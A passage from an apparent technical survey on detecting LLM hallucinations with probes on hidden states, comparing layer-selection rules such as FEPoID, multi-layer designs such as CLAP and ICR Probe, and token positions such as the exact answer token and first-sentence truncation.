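The first-peak rule from the previous section, which Wang and colleagues call First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), selects a layer without labels or probe training. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states at each layer and look for the first effective peak in the resulting curve. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it occupies three-dimensional space. Similarly, hidden states with 4,096 numbers may vary in far fewer than 4,096 independent directions.

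The estimator, TwoNN, uses only distances between points. Each point is the hidden state of one answer at the chosen layer and token position. For each point, TwoNN finds the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points lie evenly, at this small scale, on a surface of dimension d, then the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within distance r₂ of the point. A ball x times smaller in radius has only 1/x^d of the volume, so

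P(μ > x) = x^(−d), or equivalently −ln P(μ > x) = d · ln x

The second form is a straight line through the origin with slope d. TwoNN sorts the observed ratios, plots them in this form and fits the slope. For example, if half the ratios are above 1.41, the slope at that point is about 2 (0.693/0.344). If half are above 1.035, it is about 20 (0.693/0.0344). The ratios are closer to 1 in higher dimensions because most of a ball's volume then lies near its surface, which puts both neighbours at nearly the same distance.

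Repeating this at every layer gives the curve described in the previous section, often with two peaks, and Wang and colleagues want the one in the middle. Taking the first local maximum would sometimes select a small early bump on a curve that is still climbing, so they add a look-ahead window of w layers. Their rule goes through the local maxima from the first layer to the last. For a peak at layer ℓ, let e be the layer w steps later, or the last layer if that comes sooner. The rule discards the peak if both of these hold:

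- the dimension at e is higher than at ℓ
- the dimension rises at every step from ℓ+1 to e

It selects the earliest peak that survives, or the earliest peak of all if none does. Here is an invented curve for a ten-layer model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 14 | 13 | 20 | 17 |

The local maxima are at layers 2, 6 and 9. With w = 3, the window for layer 2 ends at layer 5. The dimension rises steadily over the window, from 10 to 12 to 15, and ends higher than the 11 at layer 2, so the rule discards layer 2. The window for layer 6 ends at layer 9, where the dimension is 20, again higher than at the peak. But the dimension falls from 14 to 13 between layers 7 and 8, so the rise is not steady and the rule keeps layer 6. FEPoID selects layer 6, while choosing the highest dimension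 would select layer 9.

A longer window can make the rule worse at removing early bumps. With w = 5, the window for layer 2 runs to layer 7 and includes the drop from 18 to 14. This drop interrupts the rise, so the rule keeps layer 2 and selects it. With w = 1, the rule never removes a bump, because the layer after a peak has a lower value by definition. In this example, the rule selects layer 6 only when w is 2, 3 or 4.

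Real curves seem less sensitive to w. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy changes little over a wide range of w. The one visible exception is TriviaQA when they cut answers to the first sentence. They use w = 7 for most models but w = 3 for Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers. Someone still has to choose w, and choosing it by test accuracy would undo part of the benefit of a rule that needs no labels.

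### FEPoID compared with other criteria

Wang and colleagues compared FEPoID with six other ways of choosing a layer. Three of these, like FEPoID, need no labels. The first selects the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. The second, RankMe, estimates how many directions the hidden states use, but from the singular values of the whole data matrix instead of distances between neighbours. It divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p_k, computes exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), and selects the layer with the highest result. For example, four equal singular values give 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. The third, curvature, treats the hidden states of successive tokens as points on a path, measures the average angle at which the path turns, and selects the layer where this angle is smallest.

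The remaining criteria require labels and a probe at each layer. Validation loss selects the layer whose trained probe has the lowest loss on 1,000 held-out answers (800 for one summarisation set). Relative gradient norm selects the layer where the gradient of that loss is longest relative to the probe's weight vector, on the theory that useful features produce a strong learning signal. Signal-to-noise ratio is meant to find the layer where different examples push the probe's weights in the most consistent direction.

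The table gives the average AUC of the probes at the selected layers over five question-answering (QA) datasets and two summarisation datasets. It also gives the average selection time for the Llama model on QA.

| Criterion | QA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | QA, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 | 27 |
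| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 | 45 |
| Relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 | 58 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 | 58 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 | 10 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 | 30 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 | 10 |

FEPoID has the highest average in every column, but its lead over validation loss on QA is small, at 0.7253 against 0.7250 for Llama and 0.8531 against 0.8457 for Mistral. Across the ten combinations of model and QA dataset, FEPoID did better in six, worse in one and exactly the same in three, presumably because both methods selected the same layer. Its one worse result, on TriviaQA with Llama, was also the largest difference, at 3.5 points. On three other Llama models, FEPoID was ahead by 0.4 points on one, ahead by 0.1 on another and behind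 by 0.4 on the third.

FEPoID also saves little time. It takes about 10 seconds and the validation sweep about 30, but the sweep produces a trained probe, while FEPoID users still have to train one. Even a saving of 20 seconds is small compared with the work of generating and labelling 10,000 answers, though it might matter to someone who repeats the selection hundreds of times. A better argument for FEPoID is that it could help when there are too few labels to choose a layer reliably by validation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this, since they trained on thousands of labelled examples throughout.

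The summarisation results favor FEPoID more clearly. It beats validation loss by 1.7 points for Llama and 6.0 for Mistral, and its lead on Mistral is at least five points on each dataset. That lead is too large to attribute to noise in test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 summaries. However, the evidence consists of only four layer choices, and the Llama probes are weak whichever layer is used.

The comparison also omits ranking layers by validation AUC, which most sweeps use and which may be the strongest rival. Wang and colleagues rank them by validation loss, which also depends on how confident the scores are. A probe that scores every hallucinated answer 0.55 and every correct one 0.45 has a perfect AUC and a loss of 0.60. A probe that scores every answer either 0.9 or 0.1 and is right nine times out of ten has an AUC of only 0.90 but a lower loss, 0.33. If the layers differed in a similar way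 on the summaries, ranking by AUC would close part of the gap. The tables also contain no probe at a fixed middle layer, so they don't show how much FEPoID gains over the sensible default that needs the least computation.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

A builder who tries many layers on the test set and reports the best score will overstate the probe's accuracy. If all 32 layers have a true AUC of 0.80 and their test scores have independent standard errors of 0.01, the best score will average about 0.82. In practice, every layer is scored on the same answers, so the errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the overstatement falls from about 0.02 to about 0.007.

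Published estimates of this bias are similar or smaller. Lee and colleagues checked their method with nested cross-validation, choosing the layers on inner folds and measuring accuracy on an outer fold not used for the choice. They found a bias of at most 0.010 and call it negligible. That is fair for an AUC of 0.95, but 0.010 is nearly the whole difference between their middle and best layers. Rathmayr and colleagues measured the bias from choosing the model and blending weight, not the layer. They picked the best of 84 combinations on a random half of their test set, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 400 times. The chosen combination's AUC was 0.002 too high on average.

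Whether such a bias matters depends on the size of the claimed difference. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) averages each layer's AUC over three training runs and reports the best layer's average. Averaging reduces the noise, but the paper still uses the same scores to choose the layer and to report its performance. Its main finding is that probes beat detectors based on repeated sampling by at least 0.367, which is too large a gap for selection bias to plausibly explain. But selection bias could easily explain a one-point advantage of a new probe with a tuned layer over an old probe with a fixed one.

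Even a properly run layer sweep can be over-interpreted. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues found that layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93, with a maximum of 0.943 at layer 18. When scores are this close, noise can determine which layer ranks first, so these results do not show that hallucination information is specifically at layer 18.

A good precaution is to check whether a conclusion holds for a different choice of layers. Gupta and Buscaldi did this by replacing their selected layers in SmolLM2, a small language model, with a random set of five attention and five feedforward layers. Adding a component that makes neighbouring token labels consistent still raised precision, so that finding doesn't seem to depend on their selection method. They tried only one random set, on one model and one dataset.

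### Carrying a layer to another dataset or model

Builders often reuse a layer that worked on an earlier dataset. The closest evidence on what this costs comes from the best layers that Lee and colleagues found for each model and dataset:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 18 | 18 | 18 |

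Within each model, the best layer moves by at most two layers. In Fujikawa and Sato's short-answer experiments, moving two layers from the selected one lowered pooling probes' scores by a median of half a point. Together, these results suggest that reusing a layer between similar datasets typically loses half a point or less, though this estimate is rough because the studies used different data and probes. The loss can be much larger. On CoQA, Wang and colleagues' probes scored six points lower three layers before the selected one. The loss may be larger still between dissimilar tasks. In Mrykhin and Malykh's Qwen3 models, the median best depths for TriviaQA and MedQA at the last prompt token differ by the equivalent of about 16 layers in the largest model.

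A builder who reuses a layer on a new dataset should still retrain the probe's weights. Lee and colleagues moved Mistral probes from one dataset to another and adapted them with 500 examples from the new one. The average AUC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the full new dataset. The lines between the class averages were nearly perpendicular across datasets, with a cosine of about 0.12. So the information is at similar layers on these datasets but is encoded in different directions.

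When the new dataset has few or no labels, choosing the layer using several earlier datasets is safer than using just one. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) holds out one of six QA datasets as the target and splits each of the other five into 70% for fitting and 30% for validation. For each layer, it fits a mean-difference direction on each of the five datasets and averages the five validation AUCs. It then selects the layer with the highest average and uses it for all experiments on the target, so no target label influences the choice. Averaging should also favor a layer that works reasonably well across datasets over one that works well on only one.

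There is less reason to trust a layer chosen on another model. Llama's best layer on TruthfulQA is 14 of 32. The same relative depth in Qwen2.5-7B is layer 12 of 28, six layers before Qwen's best. Using the middle layer, which is four layers too early in Qwen, lost an average of 0.011 across three models compared with using the best layer. Qwen's loss from this slightly smaller miss was therefore at most about 0.03, even if the other two models lost nothing. A new sweep takes half a minute and would avoid the loss.

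## Reading several layers at once

A hallucination detector can read several layers instead of relying on one. Probes on different layers make partly different mistakes, so combining them may cancel some errors. A combination should also lose less accuracy when the best layer is different on new data. But neighbouring layers share most of their content, so probes on them will make mostly the same mistakes.

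### Concatenating, averaging and stacking

Concatenation means joining the layers' hidden states end to end and training one probe on the result. At the full stop of the Lovelace sentence, 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each become one input of 131,072 numbers. The probe can then weight a feature positively at layer 30 and negatively at layer 14, which lets it respond to the feature's change between the two layers.

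Averaging means training a separate probe on each layer and taking the mean of their scores. Lee and colleagues do this with the five layers that have the best cross-validated AUC and call the method LayerMix. Its mean AUC was 0.954, barely above the best single layer's 0.952. LayerMix did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.9 points. Averaging the probes from every layer gave only 0.944, so including the weak layers lowered AUC more than the extra averaging raised it.

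A simple formula shows how similar the layers must be for the gain to be this small. Suppose K equally good probes give scores with variance σ² among answers that share a label, and each pair of probes has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging five probes with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by 40%, raising an AUC of 0.952 to about 0.984 if the scores follow bell curves. A rise to only 0.954 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97. This estimate is rough because real probes are not equally good, but it is consistent with layers that carry redundant information.

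Stacking trains a second classifier on the scores of the single-layer probes, so it can weight some layers more than others. CH-Wang and colleagues used it in their 2023 work on attention and feed-forward states. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, rebuilt that ensemble for Gemma-2B, with two probes per layer that each pooled 20 tokens. On TriviaQA, the stack reached an AUC of 0.773, and the best single probe, chosen on validation data, reached 0.777. When they applied both to questions about which country a city is in, the stack scored 0.664 and the single probe 0.723. Stacking didn't help on either test, though the size of the gap on the city questions is uncertain because those results varied by four to five points between runs.

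### Cross-Layer Attention Probing

Concatenation, averaging and stacking all give each layer the same weight for every answer. Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP), the method that Suresh and colleagues propose, can change the weights from one answer to the next. It reads a single position, where the model generates the marker that ends its response. For a model with 32 layers, it works as follows:

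1. It collects the hidden state after each layer, which gives 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers.
2. A learned matrix, the same for every layer, shortens each vector to 128 numbers.
3. An extra learned vector goes in front, making a sequence of 33.
4. A small transformer with one or two layers processes the sequence, and each vector takes in a weighted mix of the others.
5. A linear classifier reads the final value of the extra vector and outputs the probability of a hallucination.

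The sequence runs over layers here, where a language model's own attention runs over words. In the mix for the extra vector, the weight on layer ℓ is

a(ℓ) = exp(q·k(ℓ)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·k(m)/√d)

where q comes from the extra vector, k(ℓ) from the shortened state of layer ℓ, and d is their length. Since k(ℓ) depends on the answer, CLAP can draw mostly on layer 14 for one answer and on layer 25 for another.

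The table compares CLAP with the better of two last-layer probes, a linear probe and a small neural network. The AUCs are averages over TriviaQA, Natural Questions and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning), except that the Llama-3.1 averages leave out Natural Questions. The three columns on the right give CLAP's relative gain in AUC when each detector is trained on one dataset and tested on another, averaged over 20 such pairs.

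| Model | Last layer | CLAP | Gain over last layer, new dataset | Gain over chosen layer, new dataset | Gain over majority vote, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.781 | 4.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.885 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.712 | 0.727 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.681 | 2.4% | −1.6% | 5.9% |

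On the dataset it was trained on, CLAP gains 0.1 to 1.6 points over a last-layer probe. The last layer is a weak baseline, since Lee and colleagues gained 2.3 points, on other data, just by moving a linear probe from the last layer to the middle one. When the training data also includes up to ten sampled answers per question, CLAP's lead over the last layer is similar, at 0 to 2.0 points on sampled test answers.

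The results on new datasets are more informative because they include a "chosen layer", the one whose probe did best on validation data from the training dataset. CLAP's average gain is 3.9% over the last layer but only 1.4% over the chosen layer, or about 0.01 at an AUC of 0.70. On Llama-3.1, the newest of the five models, the chosen layer beats CLAP. A rule that picks the layer with the most confident probe for each answer beats CLAP on both Llama-3.1 and Vicuna. The majority vote is a poor substitute for averaging because it counts a barely positive score as a full vote and weights the weakest layers the same as the best.

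The attention step also probably adds little. Suresh and colleagues tested a simpler probe on Llama-7B, which shortens the states in the same way but then concatenates them and applies a linear classifier. It scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, while CLAP scored 0.820 and 0.866. They argue that attention helps on new data, where CLAP reached 0.574 and 0.558 on the city questions and a concatenation probe of similar size reached 0.568 and 0.544. These gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, and detectors with AUCs this low are of little use. Taking the maximum of each feature over the layers did clearly worse than concatenation on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at 0.774 and 0.829, perhaps because it discards which layer a value came from.

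### ICR Probe

ICR Probe describes how the hidden state changes at each layer, without passing the state itself to the classifier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, start from the update Δ that a layer makes at token t, which is the sum of its attention and feedforward additions. They want to know which block is mainly responsible for it. Comparing the sizes of the two additions would be the obvious way, but the feedforward block works on a state that already includes the attention output, so it may only be amplifying what attention brought in. Their Information Contribution to Residual Stream (ICR) score takes an indirect route:

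1. Average the attention scores over the layer's attention heads and turn them into shares that add up to 1. The shares give how strongly token t attends to each token in the text.
2. Measure how far the update Δ points in the direction of each token's hidden state, and turn these lengths into shares too.
3. Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares. This is a distance that is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

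Suppose token t gives three earlier tokens attention shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The score is 0.01 if the update's shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.37 if they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Zhang and colleagues take a low score as a sign that attention drives the update, because the update points towards the tokens the layer attended to. They take a high score as a sign that the feedforward block is adding knowledge stored in the model's weights.

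This reading is plausible but uncertain. An attention head multiplies each vector by learned matrices before adding it to the stream, so an update that comes entirely from attention can still point away from the tokens it used. Most of the score's signal also comes from how concentrated the update's direction is, not from the attention shares. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those shares with equal ones, AUC on Gemma-2 fell by only 2.8 to 5.8 points and stayed above 0.77 on all four datasets.

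To classify an answer, the method averages each layer's score over the answer's tokens and feeds these averages, one per layer (42 for Gemma-2), into a small neural network. On the HaluEval dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, the score from layer 11 of 28 alone reached an AUC of 0.769, while the network using all the layers reached 0.800.

Zhang and colleagues then removed a third of the layers at a time from the Gemma-2 probe. The table gives the AUC that remained.

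| Layers used | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8436 | 0.8142 | 0.8409 | 0.8001 |
| Without early layers (0–13) | 0.7833 | 0.8045 | 0.8132 | 0.7885 |
| Without middle layers (15–28) | 0.7774 | 0.7582 | 0.7421 | 0.7197 |
| Without deep layers (29–41) | 0.7285 | 0.7924 | 0.7936 | 0.7657 |

Removing the middle layers lowers performance by 7.5 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the deep layers and 2.7 for the early ones. Removing the middle layers also causes the largest drop of the three on SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. On HaluEval, however, performance falls by 11.5 points without the deep layers and 6.6 without the middle ones. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this exception when they conclude that the middle layers are critical.

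In a layer sweep, a probe that does well at layer 30 may only be detecting information that earlier layers added, whereas ICR scores describe each layer's own update. The result therefore independently supports the view that much of the relevant computation happens in the middle of the model, though the experiment covered only one model and one rather unusual summary of each layer.

ICR Probe had a higher AUC than Azaria and Mitchell's classifier in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.5 points. The two exceptions were on TriviaQA, where it scored 5.4 points lower with Qwen2.5 and 3.3 lower with Llama-3. Zhang and colleagues don't state which layer they used for the older classifier or whether they tuned it. Unlike that classifier, ICR Probe averages over all the tokens in the answer, so some of its advantage may come from the averaging rather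 than from its use of layers.

### A tuned single layer as the baseline

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison that the CLAP and ICR Probe experiments lack. They gave the single-layer probe its best layer and also tuned its regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a probe from fitting noise. Logistic regression with this penalty minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ loss

where the sum runs over the training examples, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. On instruction-tuned models, changing C from 1 to 0.001 raised the best layer's AUC from 0.935 to 0.957. LayerMix, with the same C, reached 0.960. Someone who compared LayerMix with the untuned probe would report a gain of 2.5 points for reading several layers, and 2.2 of those points would really come from the penalty.

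Even the remaining 0.3 points are hard to interpret, because Lee and colleagues picked the single layer in hindsight, which gives it a small unfair advantage. LayerMix is therefore a reasonable choice, since it needs the same sweep as picking one layer and only a few more seconds of training. Its advantage over the plain middle layer is larger, at 1.3 points, which they estimate would remove 15–20% of false alarms when the detector catches 90% of hallucinations. But one well-chosen layer gives most of that improvement.

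Lee and colleagues found that more elaborate designs did not beat a probe on a single layer. They trained CLAP from its official code on their own saved hidden states, and its mean AUC was 0.928, compared with 0.941 for the middle-layer probe. ICR Probe reached only 0.578. They also built twelve complex detectors of their own, some of which tracked changes across layers, and none beat regularised logistic regression on the best layer. They designed these twelve to test particular ideas about the signal, so this result is not a comparison with published systems.

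There are good reasons to be cautious about the CLAP and ICR Probe figures. CLAP trained on two thirds of the data in each round of cross-validation, while the main protocol used four fifths. Lee and colleagues don't list ICR Probe among the methods they ran from official code. They also acknowledge that both methods were designed for text that a model generates itself, whereas they tested on ready-made responses. In a small test of this difference with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the line between the class averages from ready-made texts gave an AUC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is no better than guessing.

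For a model's own answers, the closest thing to a fair test is the comparison between CLAP and a chosen layer on new datasets. CLAP did better by 1.4% on average but worse on Llama-3.1. Reading several layers probably still helps in a fair comparison, but only by around a point or less, and on the evidence so far, simple averaging works at least as well as attention.

### Parameters and overfitting

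Reading more layers usually means fitting more weights to the same labelled answers. These are the counts for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state.

| Design | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 4,097 |
| Average of five linear probes | 20,485 |
| Linear probe on all 32 states, concatenated | 131,073 |
| States shortened to 128 numbers, then concatenated | 528,000 |
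| CLAP, one or two transformer layers | 862,000 or 1.1 million |
| ICR Probe | under 16,000 |

Suresh and colleagues write that CLAP has only 15,000 parameters for a 2-billion-parameter model. That count can't include the matrix that reduces the dimension of the hidden states, which would need about 262,000 parameters for Gemma-2B.

With 5,000 training examples, a single-layer probe's 4,097 weights can almost always fit randomly assigned labels. This is why the penalty on large weights matters so much for a single layer, and it should matter more when 131,073 weights are fitted together. Averaging is less prone to overfitting than its total number of weights suggests, because each probe is fitted separately and has at most 4,097 weights. In stacking, the second classifier should learn from scores on answers that the single-layer probes didn't train on, because the probes' scores are more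 accurate on their training answers than on new ones.

CLAP's results in Lee and colleagues' experiments are consistent with overfitting. It trails the best single layer by 4.4 points on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), 1.9 on FaithDial (5,848) and 0.8 on HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000). A detector with too many weights for its data should narrow the gap as the data grow, although the three datasets differ in much more than size.

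Suresh and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. StrategyQA has only 1,832 training questions, yet CLAP matches or beats the last-layer probes on all five models when it is trained and tested on each model's most likely answers. On sampled answers to the same kind of question, CLAP's score for Llama-7B dropped to 0.516, while the last-layer linear probe still scored 0.652. CLAP did not drop this sharply on the other four models, and both Llama-7B scores are averages that varied by nearly four points between runs.

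ICR Probe avoids most of this risk by reducing each layer to one number before any training. On Gemma-2, its AUC fell by an average of 8.6% when Zhang and colleagues moved it to another dataset, compared with 10.2% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. A small classifier can still transfer poorly. ICR Probe scored 0.566 when trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA with Llama-3. Like every design here except the single-layer probe, it also needs activations from several layers while the model runs, which takes extra memory.

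## Positions to read in a short answer

Moving the probe to a better token can add more than ten points of AUC, even when the reply contains only one fact, while reading several layers instead of one adds about one point at most.

Suppose a user asks "When was Ada Lovelace born?" and the model replies "Ada Lovelace was born in 1823. She worked with Charles Babbage on" before reaching its length limit. Someone building a probe that reads a single token has four main positions to choose from.

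| Position | Token in the example | What the hidden state can reflect | What it can't reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | the question mark, or a formatting token after it | the whole question and the model's preparation for its first word | any word of the answer |
| Exact answer token | "23" | the question and the complete year | anything after the year |
| End of the first sentence | the first full stop | the whole first sentence | later corrections or contradictions |
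| Last generated token | "on" | the whole reply | nothing in the reply is out of reach |

Attention only reaches backwards, so each position in the table has access to at least as much text as the one above it. The last token still isn't always the best choice, because each hidden state also has to support the model's next prediction. At "on", for example, the model is computing what Lovelace and Babbage worked on, and anything the state still holds about the birth year is mixed in with that.

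An exact answer can span several tokens, such as "18" and "23" here. If the model samples at random, the same hidden state at "18" can lead to "15" on one run and "23" on another. The probe can respond to the year the model wrote only at "23".

### The position map

Orgad and colleagues' 2024 comparison of token positions is the usual starting point for choosing one. They tested four models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) on ten datasets, covering tasks such as trivia, film casts, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. Most datasets had 10,000 questions for training and 10,000 for testing. The models generated free-form answers with greedy decoding. After removing refusals, the team trained logistic regression probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, and used validation data to choose the layer separately for each position. They trained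 the probes on the output of the feedforward block because early tests had found no significant difference between it and the residual stream.

The map comes from probes trained at every layer and every token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, AUC was high just after the prompt, fell as the reply went on, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again near the end, though to a lower level. Nearly all the other models and datasets showed much the same pattern. AUC probably fell because the words before the answer depend little on whether the answer is right. For example, a model would write "was born in" before either a correct or an incorrect year.

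The table gives AUCs for the two instruction-tuned models. WinoBias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right one of two professions.

| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, WinoBias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
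| Token before the last | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The exact answer token has the highest AUC in every column and averages 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the last generated token. Its lead over the best of the other three positions ranges from 2 points for Llama on TriviaQA to 18 points for Mistral on mathematics. The last generated token isn't reliably better than the end of the question. For Mistral on TriviaQA, it scores 5 points lower, even though the model has written its whole answer by then.

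Orgad and colleagues also compared tokens around the answer. The last exact answer token worked better than the first one or the token before the answer, and about as well as the token just after the answer. This fits the Lovelace example, where the state at "18" comes before the error. It also suggests that a builder can read one token too late, but not too early, without losing much performance.

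Some of the gain comes from ignoring words that don't affect correctness, since it also appears in methods without a probe. One such method scores a reply by its lowest logit (the raw score the model gave to a token it chose). Restricting this method to the exact answer tokens raised its AUC for Mistral from 0.63 to 0.75 on TriviaQA and from 0.51 to 0.71 on mathematics, but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.53 on WinoBias.

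### Finding the exact answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring anything the model writes afterwards. This definition is useful for checking an extraction by hand, but it doesn't locate the tokens. For that they used a separate procedure:

1. If a task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules find the answer in the reply.
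2. For open questions, a search looks for the reference answer in the reply and uses the match if there is one.
3. If there is no match, Mistral-7B-Instruct gets the question, the reply and a few worked examples, and copies out the short answer. It has up to five tries, and its output must appear word for word in the reply.
4. If no try succeeds, the question leaves the dataset.

Wang and colleagues object to the second and third steps. A detector in use has no reference answer, and anyone who had one could check the reply against it directly. Running a second language model on each reply also requires more computation.

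The objection about reference answers applies more to the experiments than to the idea itself. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA replies, Orgad and colleagues had each of their four models extract the answers from its own output, and the models succeeded 95–99% of the time. This method needs neither a reference answer nor a second model, but it still requires another round of generation for every reply. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a smaller system to extract the answers.

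Another weakness of the mixed procedure is that it extracts the answer from most correct replies to open questions by searching for the reference answer, but from most wrong replies with Mistral. If Mistral tends to copy slightly longer or shorter phrases than the search finds, the probe could learn to recognise the extraction method instead of the error. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having GPT-4o mark the answer in every reply, right or wrong. In a manual check, GPT-4o was correct for 96.6% of the answers.

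On TriviaQA, their probes at the last exact answer token reached 0.776 for Llama-3-8B and 0.817 for Mistral-7B, several points below the scores in the table above. The shortcut could explain the gap, but so could their use of base models and only 2,000 training questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the shortcut matters, or how much.

A builder who controls the prompt can sometimes avoid extraction. Mrykhin and Malykh told their models to answer medical questions with "Answer:" and a letter, and to finish each mathematics problem with "Final answer:" and a number. If a reply follows the format, the token just before the end marker should be the exact answer token, or the last digit of the number.

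### The end of the first sentence

Wang and colleagues propose a substitute that needs neither a reference answer nor a second model. They observe that models often state the answer in their first sentence, so their method, first-sentence truncation, cuts the reply after that sentence and reads the last remaining token. A small program finds the first full stop that ends a sentence, skipping those in ellipses, decimal numbers such as 3.14, abbreviations such as "U.S." and "Dr.", and initials such as "G. Smith".

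The purpose is to avoid three kinds of noise that Wang and colleagues found after the answer, all in replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- **Inconsistent continuation.** Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model began with "No", then noted that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes.
- **Semantic drift.** Asked for an author's date of birth, it gave a date, went on to name her series and then began a sentence about the first book in it.
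- **Degenerate repetition.** Asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, it answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated this until the reply ended.

The next table compares the last generated token with the end of the first sentence. Both probes are small neural networks at the layer that FEPoID selected.

| Dataset | Llama, last token | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, last token | Mistral, first sentence |
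|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.671 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD | 0.638 | 0.890 | 0.868 | 0.877 |
| HotpotQA | 0.781 | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.815 |
| TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.881 |
| PsiloQA | 0.786 | 0.921 | 0.903 | 0.921 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

Truncation raises the average by 15.0 points for Llama but only 1.6 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues explain that Mistral usually ends its reply soon after the first sentence, so the two positions are often close together. Llama often keeps writing until it reaches the 30-token limit, so its last token is whichever word comes thirtieth, such as "of" in one of their examples. At the last token, errors are much easier to detect in Mistral than in Llama, but after truncation they are slightly easier to detect in Llama.

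The 15-point gain may therefore be smaller in practice. A model that stops by itself after a brief answer has little noise to remove, so its gain should be closer to Mistral's.

Clearer labels might also account for some of the gain. In the nationality example, the first sentence is wrong and the conclusion is right, so a grader who sees only the first sentence should mark the answer differently from one who sees the whole reply. If graders saw only the truncated answers, truncation made the labels less ambiguous as well as changing the hidden state. Methods that don't read hidden states also improved, with predictive entropy's score on Llama rising from 0.582 to 0.764. But cutting the text would help these methods even if the labels stayed the same, so their improvement doesn't show whether clearer labels contributed.

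To see whether the hidden states themselves became easier to separate, Wang and colleagues compared the distance between right and wrong answers with the spread within each group. This ratio rose on all five datasets for Llama, for instance from 0.0016 to 0.0340 on PsiloQA. They also computed the silhouette score, which measures whether each answer lies closer to its own group than to the other. They report that it improved on every dataset, but on HotpotQA it fell slightly, from −0.0001 to −0.0011. This drop is consistent with the AUC results, where truncation helped Llama least on HotpotQA.

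In short factual replies, the end of the first sentence should usually be close to the exact answer. In "Ada Lovelace was born in 1823.", the full stop is the token just after the answer, where Orgad and colleagues found almost the same accuracy as at the answer itself. The two positions are further apart when the sentence continues after the answer. The rule fails when a model reasons before it answers, as in a worked mathematics problem, where the first sentence doesn't contain the result. Orgad and colleagues also found their largest gains from using the exact answer token in mathematics.

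### Reading before the answer exists

A probe on the last prompt token can flag a likely hallucination before the model writes anything. However, it gives every sampled answer to the same prompt the same score, whether the answer is "1815" or "1823", so it can estimate how often the model gets the question wrong but not whether a particular answer is correct.

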